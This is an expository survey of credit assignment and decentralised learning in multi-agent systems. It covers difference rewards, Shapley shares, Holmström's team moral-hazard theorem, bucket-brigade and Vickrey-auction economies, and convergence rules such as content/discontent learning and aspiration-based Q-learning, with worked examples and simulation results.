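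### An experiment with 168 agents

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y · e^(−y/6) to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors, and G is the sum of these values over the week. The agents learned much like Claus and Boutilier's independent Q-learners. The researchers compared three rewards: G itself, an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended, and the difference reward with "no night" as the default.

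On average over 50 runs, agents with the shared reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the best outcome, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with the difference reward. At week 2,000 of a typical run in which all nights counted, average G was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the shared reward and 3.25 with equal shares.

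Equal shares did worst, even though they add up exactly to G. Each agent's share on a night with y visitors is e^(−y/6), which is larger on emptier nights, so the agents spread out until each night had about 24 visitors and was worth very little. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. With equal shares, an agent on the crowded night could raise its reward from almost nothing to 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors. With the difference reward, the agent would stay on the crowded night, because a seventh visitor lowers the other night's total value and the reward for moving would be about −0.03.

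The comparison may have been unfair to the shared reward, since all three groups used the same learning parameters. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* reports a later experiment with 60 agents, in which they chose the best temperature for each reward separately. The shared reward still performed poorly.

That experiment mainly compared defaults, which all give the same alignment but different amounts of noise. In different versions of the problem, agents attended between one and six nights a week. Over 20 runs per setting, "attend every night" did badly when agents attended only a few nights, while "attend no night" lost only a little as the number of nights grew. The best default was an average of all the possible actions, which no agent could take, but it needs more information. When agents attend one night each, "attend no night" requires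 an agent to know only how full its own night was, whereas the average action requires it to know the attendance on all seven.

Wolpert and Tumer's analysis suggests going further and subtracting the average of G over the learner's own possible actions, weighted by their current probabilities. They call the result the "aristocrat utility". But those probabilities change once the learner starts learning from this reward, so the reward is no longer the right one.

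### Where does the counterfactual come from?

A difference reward requires the value of G for a joint action that the learners did not take. An engineer who has a formula for G can calculate that value. Otherwise, the engineer needs a simulator that can replay the same moment, or has to train a network to estimate the value.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared these options. Eight simulated firefighting units, made up of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a randomly spreading fire on a 64 × 64 grid. To calculate a unit's difference reward, the simulator replays one step without that unit's firefighting but with the same random events. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, with eight training runs for each reward. The scores are trimmed averages of how much burned, so lower is better:

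| What each unit learned from | Burn score (%) |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6 |
| Local reward for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7 |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9 |
| Credit estimated by a network | 27.0 |

The network in the last row predicts the team's future reward for each action a unit could take and subtracts the unit's average over those actions, so it is a learned version of the aristocrat utility. Moghaddasi examined four of these networks. They explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's results, but the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as did untrained networks. The spread of the fire depends far more on chance than on one unit's choice, so a network can predict the team's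 results well and still get the effect of that choice wrong.

Replay can also add noise to the difference reward if the two versions of a step use different random events. When Moghaddasi ran it this way, the reward's variance rose 934-fold, and almost half of the rewards were negative, even though firefighting can never make a fire worse in this simulator.

The replayed reward covers only one step, so it is not fully aligned with the total area burned. A crew that clears a strip of ground gets no reward when it does so if the fire reaches the strip ten steps later. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps to correct this.

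Difference rewards also carry no information when a task needs several learners and too few are taking part. If three robots have to lift a box and only one is there, removing that robot changes nothing, so its difference reward is zero. Moghaddasi describes a 2016 method, D++, that adds imaginary copies of the learner and measures how G changes. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead treats G as a sum of rewards that need one, two or more cooperating agents, and considers credit at each level. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies counterfactual rewards to teams of language models, measuring each model's credit by removing it from the team.

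### Shares that add up to the output

Difference rewards rarely add up to G. Suppose two machines work on a job worth 1. If either could finish it alone, each has a difference reward of 0. If the job needs both, each has a difference reward of 1. This mismatch doesn't matter in software, where a reward is only a number, but it does when the parts belong to different firms that have to divide a real income.

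The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always adds up. Let the learners join the group one at a time, in random order. A learner's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group:

share of i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of learners, S runs over all groups that do not contain i, and v(S) is what group S achieves without the rest. Each of the two machines gets 1/2, whether the job needs one of them or both.

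*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley shares for teams of language models and argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. The two machines are a counterexample, since the redundant one receives half. This can misalign the shares with G. Suppose that either machine can do the job, which is worth 1, and that running a machine costs 0.3. G is then 0.7 with one machine running and 0.4 with both. With Shapley shares, a machine earns 0.2 when both run and 0 when it is off, so both keep running. The potential function of these shares is 0, 0.7 and 0.9 for zero, one and two running machines, so it peaks with both running, while G peaks with one. With difference rewards, each machine would receive −0.3 when both run, so one of them would switch off.

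Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. With 20 learners, an exact calculation requires the value of about a million groups, while difference rewards require 21 values of G.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that a team faces a more basic problem when it can observe only its total output. Each of n members, with n at least 2, chooses an effort a_i at a cost of v_i(a_i). The efforts together produce an output x. Member i receives a payment s_i(x) that depends only on x, and the payments always add up to x. The efficient efforts maximise output minus the total cost of effort. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that if the efficient efforts are all positive, no such sharing rule makes them a Nash equilibrium.

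Smooth sharing rules cannot give every member an incentive to make the efficient effort. A member makes that effort only if its payment rises by 1 for every extra unit of output it produces. With n members, total payments would have to rise by n, but only one extra unit is available to share. A rule with sudden jumps does not help. If one member slacks and output falls by a small amount ε, that member saves effort worth about ε. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's payment must fall by at least that much to deter slacking. The payments must therefore fall by about nε in total, although output has fallen by only ε.

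The loss can be large. Suppose output is the sum of the members' efforts, and an effort of a costs the member a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives ten members a total surplus of 5. If they split the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what its extra effort produces, so each makes an effort of 0.1 and the total surplus falls to 0.95.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) concludes that a team can use an outside principal to run a payment scheme that does not balance the budget. Border gives an example of such a scheme. With two members and the same costs, the principal could pay each member 0.9 if output reaches the efficient level of 2, and nothing otherwise. Each then gains by making the efficient effort, which costs 0.5. But in a second equilibrium neither makes any effort, because one member alone would have to produce 2 at a cost of 2. Two learners that start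 with low effort would still earn nothing after any small change, so they would have no reward to learn from.

A designer can avoid the theorem more easily when rewards are numbers instead of money. If all n learners receive G, the total reward is n times the output, and each learner receives the full value of its own contribution.

Teams that divide real money have other solutions, under further conditions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that a budget-balancing contract can work if the members dislike risk enough or can pay large enough fines. In the most widely applicable version, low output leads to a lottery in which one member receives everything and all the others pay. The lottery would not deter learning automata, because their mean dynamics depend only on average rewards. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that measuring output in more than one way can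 also help. If each member chooses a single effort level, two measures are generally enough for a team of ten, but a team of two needs three.

### Markets for the right to act

An auction can produce local rewards without anyone calculating a counterfactual. In the bucket brigade, which the computer scientist John Holland described in 1985, simple rules bid for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the winners of the previous step. If the last rule in a chain earns 10 from the environment and has bid 9, the rule before it receives 9 and still gains 1 if it bid 8. The reward travels back along the chain to the rules that made the success possible.

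Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that Holland's systems never linked rules into long chains that solved interesting problems. They blame the sharing of reward among rules that were active at the same time. A rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its own action did harm.

Baum and Durdanovic's system, Hayek, auctions the whole world to one small computer program at a time. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward from the environment plus the next winner's bid. Programs that grow rich create mutated copies of themselves, and Hayek removes those whose wealth falls below their starting capital. Each program's payment goes in full to another program, so if all the programs make only profitable trades, a new one can earn money only by increasing what the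 environment pays the group as a whole. Baum and Durdanovic expect programs that make bad trades to go broke.

Starting from random code, Hayek learned to copy stacks of coloured blocks and solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high. The best competing method solved stacks of at most eight. Baum and Durdanovic then changed the system's rules to test the explanation. When they allowed money to appear from nowhere, the programs learned to collect it without solving the hard problems. When they chose the winner at random, with each program's chance proportional to its bid, Hayek never solved stacks of more than six blocks.

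In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that a market of self-interested learners can serve a global objective. Each part of their system can change the state of the world in one fixed way, and it learns only how much to bid for the chance to act. The highest bidder acts but pays the second-highest bid, as in an auction the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each part does best by bidding what acting is worth to it, whatever the others do. If that value equals the long-run reward to the whole system when the part acts now and the system acts optimally afterwards, the part with the highest value wins and the system acts optimally.

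Nobody knows these values in advance, so Chang and colleagues derive them from the bids. A winner's income is the immediate reward plus the discounted winning bid at the next step. This weakens the guarantee, because a part's income now depends on how later parts bid. It also allows bubbles. A winner that pays only the second-highest bid can overbid without paying more, and its inflated bid raises the income of the part before it. Chang and colleagues therefore give every part at least one clone that can make the same change. When clones bid the same amount, the two highest bids are equal, and the winner pays what its predecessor receives.

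Their main theorem is that, in a system with clones, every part bidding its true long-run value is a Nash equilibrium. It does not establish that learning leads there or that no worse equilibrium exists. Suppose that acting is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, and that they bid 100 and 0. The first part wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, and the system takes the worse action. Adding clones that also bid 0 would not remove this equilibrium. If clones share one bidding policy, as they did in an experiment with rotated digits, the first part's clone would also bid 100, and the winner would lose 99.

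In one test, the parts had to move along a chain of six states to reach a reward at the end. Systems without clones failed to learn the best policy. Adding clones was not enough, because the parts drew their bids at random and two clones rarely bid the same amount. When the previous winner received the highest bid but the new winner paid only the second-highest, a bubble formed, and the part that moved away from the goal outbid the part that moved towards it. Systems did best when the previous winner received exactly what the new winner paid. With this rule, a system with clones also learned to straighten and centre images of digits for a fixed classifier, which then recognised about 93 per cent of them. In a navigation task with two rooms, it adapted to a changed goal faster than a single learner that chose among the same ready-made skills. These are small tasks, and Chang and colleagues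 describe the learning dynamics of such systems as an open problem.

A later system, *Economy of Minds*, applies auctions and selection to language-model agents. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, one group of agents' accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57 per cent. That is a comparison with the group's own starting point, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the auctions.

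## Can learners that do not communicate be made to find the best joint choice?

Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar remarked in 1994 that decentralised rules like theirs cannot guarantee the best joint action. A team that follows one can stop at an inferior mode. Later researchers obtained the guarantee by giving learners something that linear reward-inaction lacks, such as a larger memory, a source of noise, a second internal variable or a shared clock.

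### Remembering every joint action

An estimator algorithm keeps running averages of past rewards alongside the action probabilities. In the best-known version, called pursuit, the learner moves its probabilities a fraction b towards the action with the highest estimate in every round, whatever the latest reward was:

p(k+1) = p(k) + b · (e_best − p(k)).

In a team, each learner stores the average payoff of every joint action and values each of its own actions at the highest average among the joint actions that include it. In the climbing game, these values match those of optimistic learners, so both learners pursue a. Unlike the optimists' maxima, averages also work when payoffs are random. When b is small, the learners try every joint action many times before their probabilities settle, and they very probably end at the best one.

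The table of averages grows quickly with the number of learners. Ten learners with four actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, and each learner needs its own copy of the table. Each learner also has to see what the other nine did in every round, which already amounts to communication. A team that can do all this hardly needs decentralised learning, since any member could look up the best joint action and tell the others.

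### Shaking the team out of an inferior mode

Thathachar and Phansalkar (1995), in *Learning the global maximum with parameterized learning automata*, kept the learners ignorant of each other and added noise instead. Their automaton stores a vector of real numbers and calculates its action probabilities from them. After each reward, it changes the vector by a step that follows the slope of the expected payoff and by a random push. The automata exchange no information. For small steps, the team's combined state u follows a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that rolls downhill while other particles knock it about. In its simplest form, with f(u) for the expected payoff, σ for the strength of the noise and W for a purely random motion, the equation is

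du = ∇f(u) dt + σ dW.

In the long run, the probability density at u is proportional to e^(2f(u)/σ²), so weak noise concentrates the team near the global maximum.

Weak noise also slows the team's move to the better mode. For the writer and the reader to get from (old, old), with a payoff of 0.6, to (new, new), with a payoff of 0.9, their expected payoff must first fall by 0.19, to the 0.41 of the mixed equilibrium. With σ² = 0.1, the density at the better mode is about 400 times that at the worse one. Halving σ² raises this ratio to about 160,000, but the crossing time grows roughly as e^(2 × 0.19/σ²), so it becomes about 47 times as long. Thathachar and Phansalkar report reasonable rates of convergence in simulations of common-payoff games and pattern recognition.

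Log-linear learning puts the noise into the choice of action. This is the rule that Blume analysed, in which one learner at a time reconsiders its action. In a team, where the potential is G, the share of time at each joint action is proportional to e^(G/T). To see why, take two joint actions, a and a′, that differ only in learner i's choice. The probability of moving from a to a′ in one round is

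(1/N) · e^(G(a′)/T) / Z,

where Z adds up the same exponential over all of learner i's options and is therefore the same in both directions. If the team spends time at a in proportion to e^(G(a)/T), the flow from a to a′ is proportional to e^(G(a)/T) · e^(G(a′)/T). The flow back is the same, so the shares stay as they are.

In the climbing game, a team spends about 97 per cent of its time at (a, a) when T = 1 and about 99.96 per cent when T = 0.5. But a team that starts at (b, b) has to pass through a payoff of 0 to reach (a, a). Getting there takes about 3,300 rounds on average at T = 1 and about 2.8 million at T = 0.5.

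The original rule requires each learner to know what every one of its actions would earn at that moment, and to wait its turn. The control engineers Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma later showed that a learner can instead try an action for one round and compare the reward with its previous one, provided that learners experiment so rarely that two seldom do so at once. The rule still requires a potential function and finds that function's maximum, which may not maximize the designer's objective unless the learners are a team.

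### Content and discontent learners

A wind farm has no obvious potential function. Each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways that engineers cannot model well, and its controller can measure only the turbine's own output. Menon and Baras use this example in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* to explain why an engineer might want a rule that maximises the total payoff without knowing anything about how the payoffs depend on each other.

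Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, proposed such a rule. Each learner remembers an action, the payoff it received for that action, and a "mood", which is a label with two values, content and discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and never quite reach 1. The rule has a small noise parameter ε and an exponent c, which must be larger than the number of learners N. In each round, a learner does the following:

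1. If it is content, it repeats its remembered action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise tries another one at random. If it is discontent, it picks any of its actions with equal probability.
2. If it was content, repeated its action and received exactly the payoff it remembers, it changes nothing.
3. In all other cases, it stores the new action and the new payoff u. It then becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

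With ε = 0.01, a learner becomes content 63 per cent of the time after a payoff of 0.9, 10 per cent of the time after a payoff of 0.5, and less than 2 per cent of the time after a payoff of 0.1.

Suppose all N learners are content. Nothing happens until one of them experiments, which takes about 1/(N · ε^c) rounds. The experiment changes somebody's payoff, and that learner usually becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. This disturbs others, until everyone is discontent. The group now tries joint actions at random, and the probability that all its members become content with a particular joint action a in the same round is

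ε^(1−u₁) · ε^(1−u₂) · … · ε^(1−u_N) = ε^(N−W(a)),

where W(a) is the total payoff. No learner knows W(a), but their separate random decisions multiply to a probability that depends only on W(a).

All settled arrangements last about equally long, whatever their totals, but the group enters those with high totals more easily and so spends more time in them. If two joint actions have totals W and W′, the group divides its time between them in the ratio of 1 to ε^(W−W′) for small ε, so the share of time spent at the highest total approaches one as ε goes to zero. The condition on c makes the settled periods longer than the searches between them.

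Menon and Baras simulated two learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each receives 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, and a lone defector receives 2/3 while its partner gets nothing. The payoffs therefore total 1 when both cooperate and 2/3 otherwise. By the ratio above, the pair should cooperate about 61 per cent of the time at ε = 0.01, 77 per cent at 0.001 and 88 per cent at 0.0001. In the simulation, the total settled at 1 for the two smaller values of ε, after a longer discontent period, but did not settle there for ε = 0.01. The total was steady partly because settled periods are long. At ε = 0.001, a content pair stays settled for more than 500,000 rounds on average, whether or not it is cooperating.

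Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of this game, and learning automata would drift away from it. The content-or-discontent rule keeps the pair cooperating because its learners do not simply pursue their own reward. A content learner that tries defecting receives 2/3 instead of 1/2, but with ε = 0.01 it becomes discontent 78 per cent of the time, whereas a self-interested learner would keep defecting to get the 2/3. The designer therefore has to install the rule in every part of the system and be able to rely on it staying there. If one partner always defects, the other learner will defect most of the time too.

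*Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) gives a related rule that stays closer to self-interest. It selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which in this Prisoner's Dilemma would be mutual defection. In a team, the two rules have the same target because the best joint action is always an equilibrium.

### When discontent does not spread

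The argument requires discontent to spread from one learner to all the others. Marden and colleagues therefore assume interdependence, meaning that for any current joint action and any group that leaves out at least one learner, the group's members can change the payoff of at least one outsider by changing their own actions.

The writer rewarded only for its own speed violates the interdependence condition, since nothing the reader does affects the writer's payoff. The writer will be content with the old format however badly the reader fares. Menon and Baras suggest adding the payoffs of a learner's neighbours to its own, which can restore interdependence but requires the neighbours to report their payoffs. A team can also violate the condition. If three robots must lift a box together and none is lifting, one robot acting alone cannot change anyone's payoff.

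The rule also treats any change in payoff as a sign that some learner has changed its action. A turbine in gusty wind would measure a slightly different output in every round, so it could not remain content for long even if no other turbine changed its setting. Learning automata are slow and can settle on a joint choice that is not the best, but they still settle when rewards are random.

### Learners in a system with changing states

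In the games so far, only the learners change. If their actions also affect the state of the system, an action with a low payoff now may lead to a better state later, so a learner can judge a way of acting only by following it for a while.

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, solve this problem with a common timetable. They divide time into long phases. Within a phase, each learner follows one fixed policy, meaning a choice of action for every state, apart from occasional random trials. Every learner thus faces an environment that stays still, and ordinary Q-learning works. The learner keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the long-run cost of taking action u in state x. When it observes a cost and a next state x′, it adds

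α · [cost + β · min_v Q(x′, v) − Q(x, u)],

where α is the learning rate and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future costs. At the end of the phase, a learner whose policy is already a best reply to the others keeps it. Any other learner switches to a best reply with some probability and otherwise waits. The waiting prevents two mismatched learners from swapping actions for ever.

If the phases are long enough and the random trials rare enough, the learners are at an equilibrium with probability as close to one as the designer likes. If the phases also grow suitably, the learners almost surely settle permanently on one equilibrium. The theorem covers all teams and every other game in which some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium from every starting point. But the equilibrium may be inferior, and no learner would then have a reason to switch.

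In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) make a learner's chance of trying a random policy depend on how well its current policy is doing. At the end of each phase, the learner adds up the estimated costs of its policy over all states. It compares the sum with its aspiration level, which is the lowest such sum in the last W phases plus a small tolerance. It then picks a random policy with a small probability γ if it meets that level, and with a larger probability κ if it falls short. In a team, everyone's cost is lowest at the same joint policies, so the learners tend to meet their aspiration levels together and to search together.

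Safe experimentation dynamics, an older rule for teams without states, works on the same principle. As Yongacoglu and colleagues describe it, each learner keeps a baseline action and cost, occasionally tries other actions, and adopts one as soon as it brings a lower cost. A single lucky result would leave such a learner with a baseline it can never match. The window of W phases avoids this problem by letting learners forget aspirations that came from an estimation error.

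If the learners could tell without error whether their joint policy was the best, the share of phases they spend at it would be at least

1 − Σγ / (Σγ + Π(κ/m)),

where m is the number of policies each learner has, Σ adds over the learners and Π multiplies over them. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that real learners come as close as desired to this ideal process when the phases and the window are long enough.

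Their test has two learners, two states and two actions. In the high-cost state, the learners can either pay 10 and probably stay there, or pay 13 and probably move to the low-cost state. There are three inferior equilibria. The table gives the percentage of phases at the best joint policy:

| Aspiration level and response to falling short | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
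| From recent costs; best replies, some random policies | 64 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| From recent costs; always a random policy | 43 | 78 | 86 | 95 |
| Fixed in advance; best replies, some random policies | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 |
| Fixed in advance; no change, some random policies | 24 | 56 | 72 | 91 |

In the second row, κ is 1 and each learner has four policies, so the formula gives 38, 76, 86 and 97 per cent. The simulated learners used phases of 5,000 rounds and a window of only 50 phases, and did about as well as learners that never misjudge. But the proof's conditions require a window of more than 300 million phases at γ = 0.001.

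The fixed aspiration in the last two rows assumes that someone knows in advance roughly what cost the team can achieve, but it allows a stronger theorem. If every joint policy satisfies either all the learners or none of them, the learners can stop experimenting once satisfied, and they almost surely settle permanently on a satisfactory policy.

### One bit of communication

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each learner send the others a single bit. Time again runs in phases, and in each exploration phase every learner picks a policy at random. At the end of the phase, each learner estimates its long-run reward U and the most it could have earned against the same partners. It then broadcasts 1 to all the others if it is content, or 0 if it is discontent.

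A learner that could have gained more than a set tolerance by deviating always sends the bit 0. Otherwise it sends 1 with probability ξ^(C−U), where ξ lies between 0 and 1, U is the learner's reward, and C is at least as large as any possible reward. These probabilities multiply across learners, as in the rule of Marden and colleagues, so the chance that everyone sends 1 depends on the total reward. Each learner counts how often it was using each of its policies when everyone sent 1, and finally adopts the policy with the highest count.

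With the bit, learners no longer have to discover from their own payoffs that somebody is discontent, so the method does not need interdependence and works even when one learner cannot affect another. The designer can change the objective by changing the signalling probabilities. For example, if each learner uses the logarithm of its reward in place of U, the group maximises the product of the rewards, which penalises outcomes that leave one learner with very little. With a wide tolerance, the group maximises welfare over all joint policies, and with a narrow one, only over near-equilibria.

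Kiremitci and colleagues proved that the expected welfare lost over T rounds is at most the sum of a constant, a term that grows like log T, and a term proportional to T times the rate of random trial actions. The theorem assumes that the best equilibrium is unique, that ξ is small enough to make it stand out, and that the estimates in each phase are accurate. It covers a version that explores before committing and one that mixes exploring and committing.

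They tested both versions on random games with three learners, three states and three actions, which have 19,683 joint policies. In one set of games, reaching the best total required at least one learner to give up a much higher reward of its own. Averaged over 50 runs, welfare rose quickly and levelled off close to the optimum. In another set, where the learners had to find the best equilibrium, welfare also rose towards its target. Exploration took a million phases of 200 or 250 rounds, enough to try every joint policy about 50 times.

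So the learners found the best of 19,683 options by trying all of them repeatedly, and the theorem assumes far more trials than they used. For the first set of games, its formula for the exploration length gives more than 10¹⁸ phases. Growth is logarithmic in T, but the constant multiplying log T contains the number of joint policies raised to a high power.

All learners also have to use the same ξ. Kiremitci and colleagues note that a learner with a smaller ξ increases its own weight in the total that the group maximises. Someone who controls one part of the system could therefore shift the objective in that part's favour without breaking the protocol.

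### How long the guarantees take

The rule of Marden and colleagues shows how the waiting times grow. Let each learner have two actions, let the best joint action pay everyone 0.8, and set c barely above N. Starting from a discontent group, the search for this joint action takes roughly 2^N · ε^(−0.2N) rounds, and any settled arrangement then lasts about 1/(N · ε^N) rounds:

| Learners | Search, ε = 0.01 | Settled, ε = 0.01 | Search, ε = 0.001 | Settled, ε = 0.001 |
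|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5,000 | 63 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2 billion | 32,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10 million | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion | 10²⁹ |

With ten learners, the group in practice stays at the first joint action it settles on. The long-run guarantee is then of little use, and the result depends on whether the group settles on the best joint action first. Joint actions with higher total payoffs are more likely to come first, but at ε = 0.01 one whose total is 0.5 below the best is still a tenth as likely as the best. Ten learners with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so a few dozen slightly inferior ones can easily be more likely, taken together, than the best.

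An engineer can also start with a large ε and reduce it. Menon and Baras proved that the probability of playing the best joint action then tends to one if ε shrinks slowly enough that the sum of ε^c over all rounds is infinite. If ε shrinks as a power of the round number t, the fastest rate that meets this condition is t^(−1/c). At that rate, ε reaches 0.01 after a million rounds with two learners and c = 3, and after 10²² rounds with ten learners and c = 11. In their simulation with two learners, Menon and Baras used 1/√t, which is slightly too fast for the theorem because c must exceed 2, but the learners still found the best joint action. Their paper left open how quickly the method converges.

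The aspiration rule scales similarly. If ten learners with four policies each choose at random whenever they fall short of their aspirations, they need about a million phases to find a unique best joint policy. Under the formula above, they are guaranteed to spend 95 per cent of the time at that policy only if each satisfied learner experiments no more than about once in 200 million phases.

Twenty learners with two actions each have about a million joint actions. If the payoffs follow no pattern, even a central planner would need about half a million trials on average to find the best one, so decentralisation is not the main cause of the times above. Any rule that guarantees the optimum in every game has to allow for payoffs without a pattern. The Goore game is easier because only the number of yes votes matters, and a designer who knows of such a pattern can use a faster rule.

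### If the environment changes first

These theorems assume that the payoffs stay the same throughout the search. An engineer's system may change long before ten learners have finished.

Content learners notice at once when a change alters their payoffs at the current joint action, because they compare those payoffs with the ones they remember. They then usually become discontent and start a new search. But if another joint action becomes better while the current payoffs stay the same, no learner notices until one experiments, which takes about 5,000 rounds for a pair with ε = 0.01. Under the shrinking ε of Menon and Baras, the wait grows longer as the system runs. If ε shrinks as fast as their theorem allows, as t^(−1/c), a pair that has been content for a million rounds has an even chance of going another 400,000 without experimenting.

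The single-bit method that explores and then commits stops exploring once it has committed. The version that mixes the two keeps exploring, but less and less often, and it never discards old counts. In the simulation by Kiremitci and colleagues, that version explored in about 620,000 of the first million phases. If a change came at that point, it would need more than five million further phases to explore that many times again.

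The aspiration rule of Yongacoglu and colleagues can recover because its learners never stop experimenting and their old aspirations eventually expire. If costs rise permanently, the learners at first fall short of those aspirations whatever they do, so they keep searching. With the simulation's settings, the old aspirations expire after 50 phases, or 250,000 rounds. With the window that the proof requires, the learners would spend more than 300 million phases pursuing a cost they can no longer achieve.

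## What happens when a single agent is built from many learners?

Learners can find the best joint action sooner if their payoffs follow a pattern, as they often do when the learners make up one agent. An agent with one automaton for each situation it can be in has no inferior equilibria if it keeps returning to every situation. A neural network whose units all learn from a common reward can have many inferior equilibria, and its learning also gets noisier as the network grows.

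### One automaton in each state

In a Markov decision process, an agent picks an action in each state, and that action brings a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. Wheeler and Narendra (1986), in *Decentralized learning in finite Markov chains*, put a separate learning automaton in each state that offers a choice of actions. The automata have no prior information about the rewards or transition probabilities. Wheeler and Narendra prove that, with small enough learning steps, the group converges to the policy with the highest long-run average reward.

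An automaton gets feedback only when the system returns to its state. It then receives the reward the whole system has collected since the automaton last acted and the number of steps that have passed. It adds each number to a running total for the action it took. Its local reward is the total reward for that action divided by the total time.

Suppose a pump is either clear or clogged:

| State and action | Reward | Chance of changing state |
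|---|---|---|
| Clear: run fast | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clear: run slowly | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Clogged: push on | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Clogged: clean | 0 | 0.9 |

If the clogged-state automaton always cleans, a trip that begins with running fast earns 1.0 and takes 1 + 0.5/0.9 steps on average, or about 1.56. The ratio is 0.643, which is exactly the long-run reward per step of the policy "run fast, clean". The automaton has to divide total reward by total steps across trips. If it averaged each trip's reward per step instead, short trips would count for too much and its estimate for running fast would be 0.74.

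Each automaton's reward therefore approaches the long-run reward of the whole policy, so the automata form a team. The payoffs are:

| | Clogged: push on | Clogged: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: fast | 0.417 | 0.643 |
| Clear: slow | 0.450 | 0.540 |

The better speed depends on what the clogged-state automaton does, much as the writer's better format depended on the reader. But this table has only one equilibrium. "Slow, push on" is not an equilibrium because the clogged-state automaton gains by switching to cleaning, and the automaton that sets the speed then gains by running fast.

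### Why single changes are enough

Write g for the long-run reward per step of the current policy, and h(i) for how much a start in state i is worth compared with other starts. The advantage of action a in state i is

A_i(a) = r(i, a) + Σ_j P(j | i, a) · h(j) − h(i) − g.

This is what the agent gains by taking a once and then returning to its current policy. The actions it already uses have an advantage of zero. Now take any other policy, with long-run reward g′ and action σ(i) in state i, and let μ′(i) be the share of time it spends there. Averaging the advantages over that time gives

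g′ − g = Σ_i μ′(i) · A_i(σ(i)).

The h terms cancel because, in the long run, the average of h over the next states equals its average over the current ones.

If the new policy differs from the old one in a single state, the sum has only one term. As long as the agent visits that state, the change helps exactly when its advantage is positive. So if no single-state change helps, then no advantage is positive. The sum therefore cannot be positive for any new policy, and the current policy is the best one.

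Under the policy "slow, push on", running fast has an advantage of −0.2 and cleaning has an advantage of 0.9. The policy "run fast, clean" leaves the pump clear 64.3 per cent of the time, so switching to it gains 0.643 × (−0.2) + 0.357 × 0.9 = 0.193, which raises the reward from 0.450 to 0.643. In the climbing game, the gain from switching together can't be calculated from the separate advantages in this way. Two learners that each lose by switching alone from (b, b) can gain by switching together, because they act in the same round and the payoff can depend on their combination of actions in any way.

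### What the guarantee needs

The argument requires the agent to keep visiting every state, whatever its policy. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays at home, or 0.2 for a step spent travelling to a workshop. At the workshop it takes either a good action, which earns 1, or a bad one, which earns 0, and then returns home. Travelling therefore averages 0.6 per step with the good action and 0.1 with the bad one. If the workshop automaton favours the bad action, the home automaton learns to stay. The agent then never reaches the workshop, so the automaton there never learns, and the average reward stays at 0.5, which neither automaton can raise alone.

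Wheeler and Narendra's 1986 paper includes a convergence result for teams whose game has a unique equilibrium, but a decision process can have several optimal policies. Chang (2009), in *Decentralized Learning in Finite Markov Chains*, pointed out that the 1986 proof was incomplete and repaired it by adding a condition that guarantees a unique optimal policy. By the formula above, the optimal policy is unique exactly when every action it does not use has a negative advantage. The gap in the proof looks less serious than an inferior equilibrium would be, since all the optimal policies earn the same.

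Chang also proposed a different algorithm, based on simulation and fictitious play, in which players respond to the record of what the others have done. When the optimal policy is unique, this algorithm converges to it with probability one. The 1986 result is weaker because it depends on small steps.

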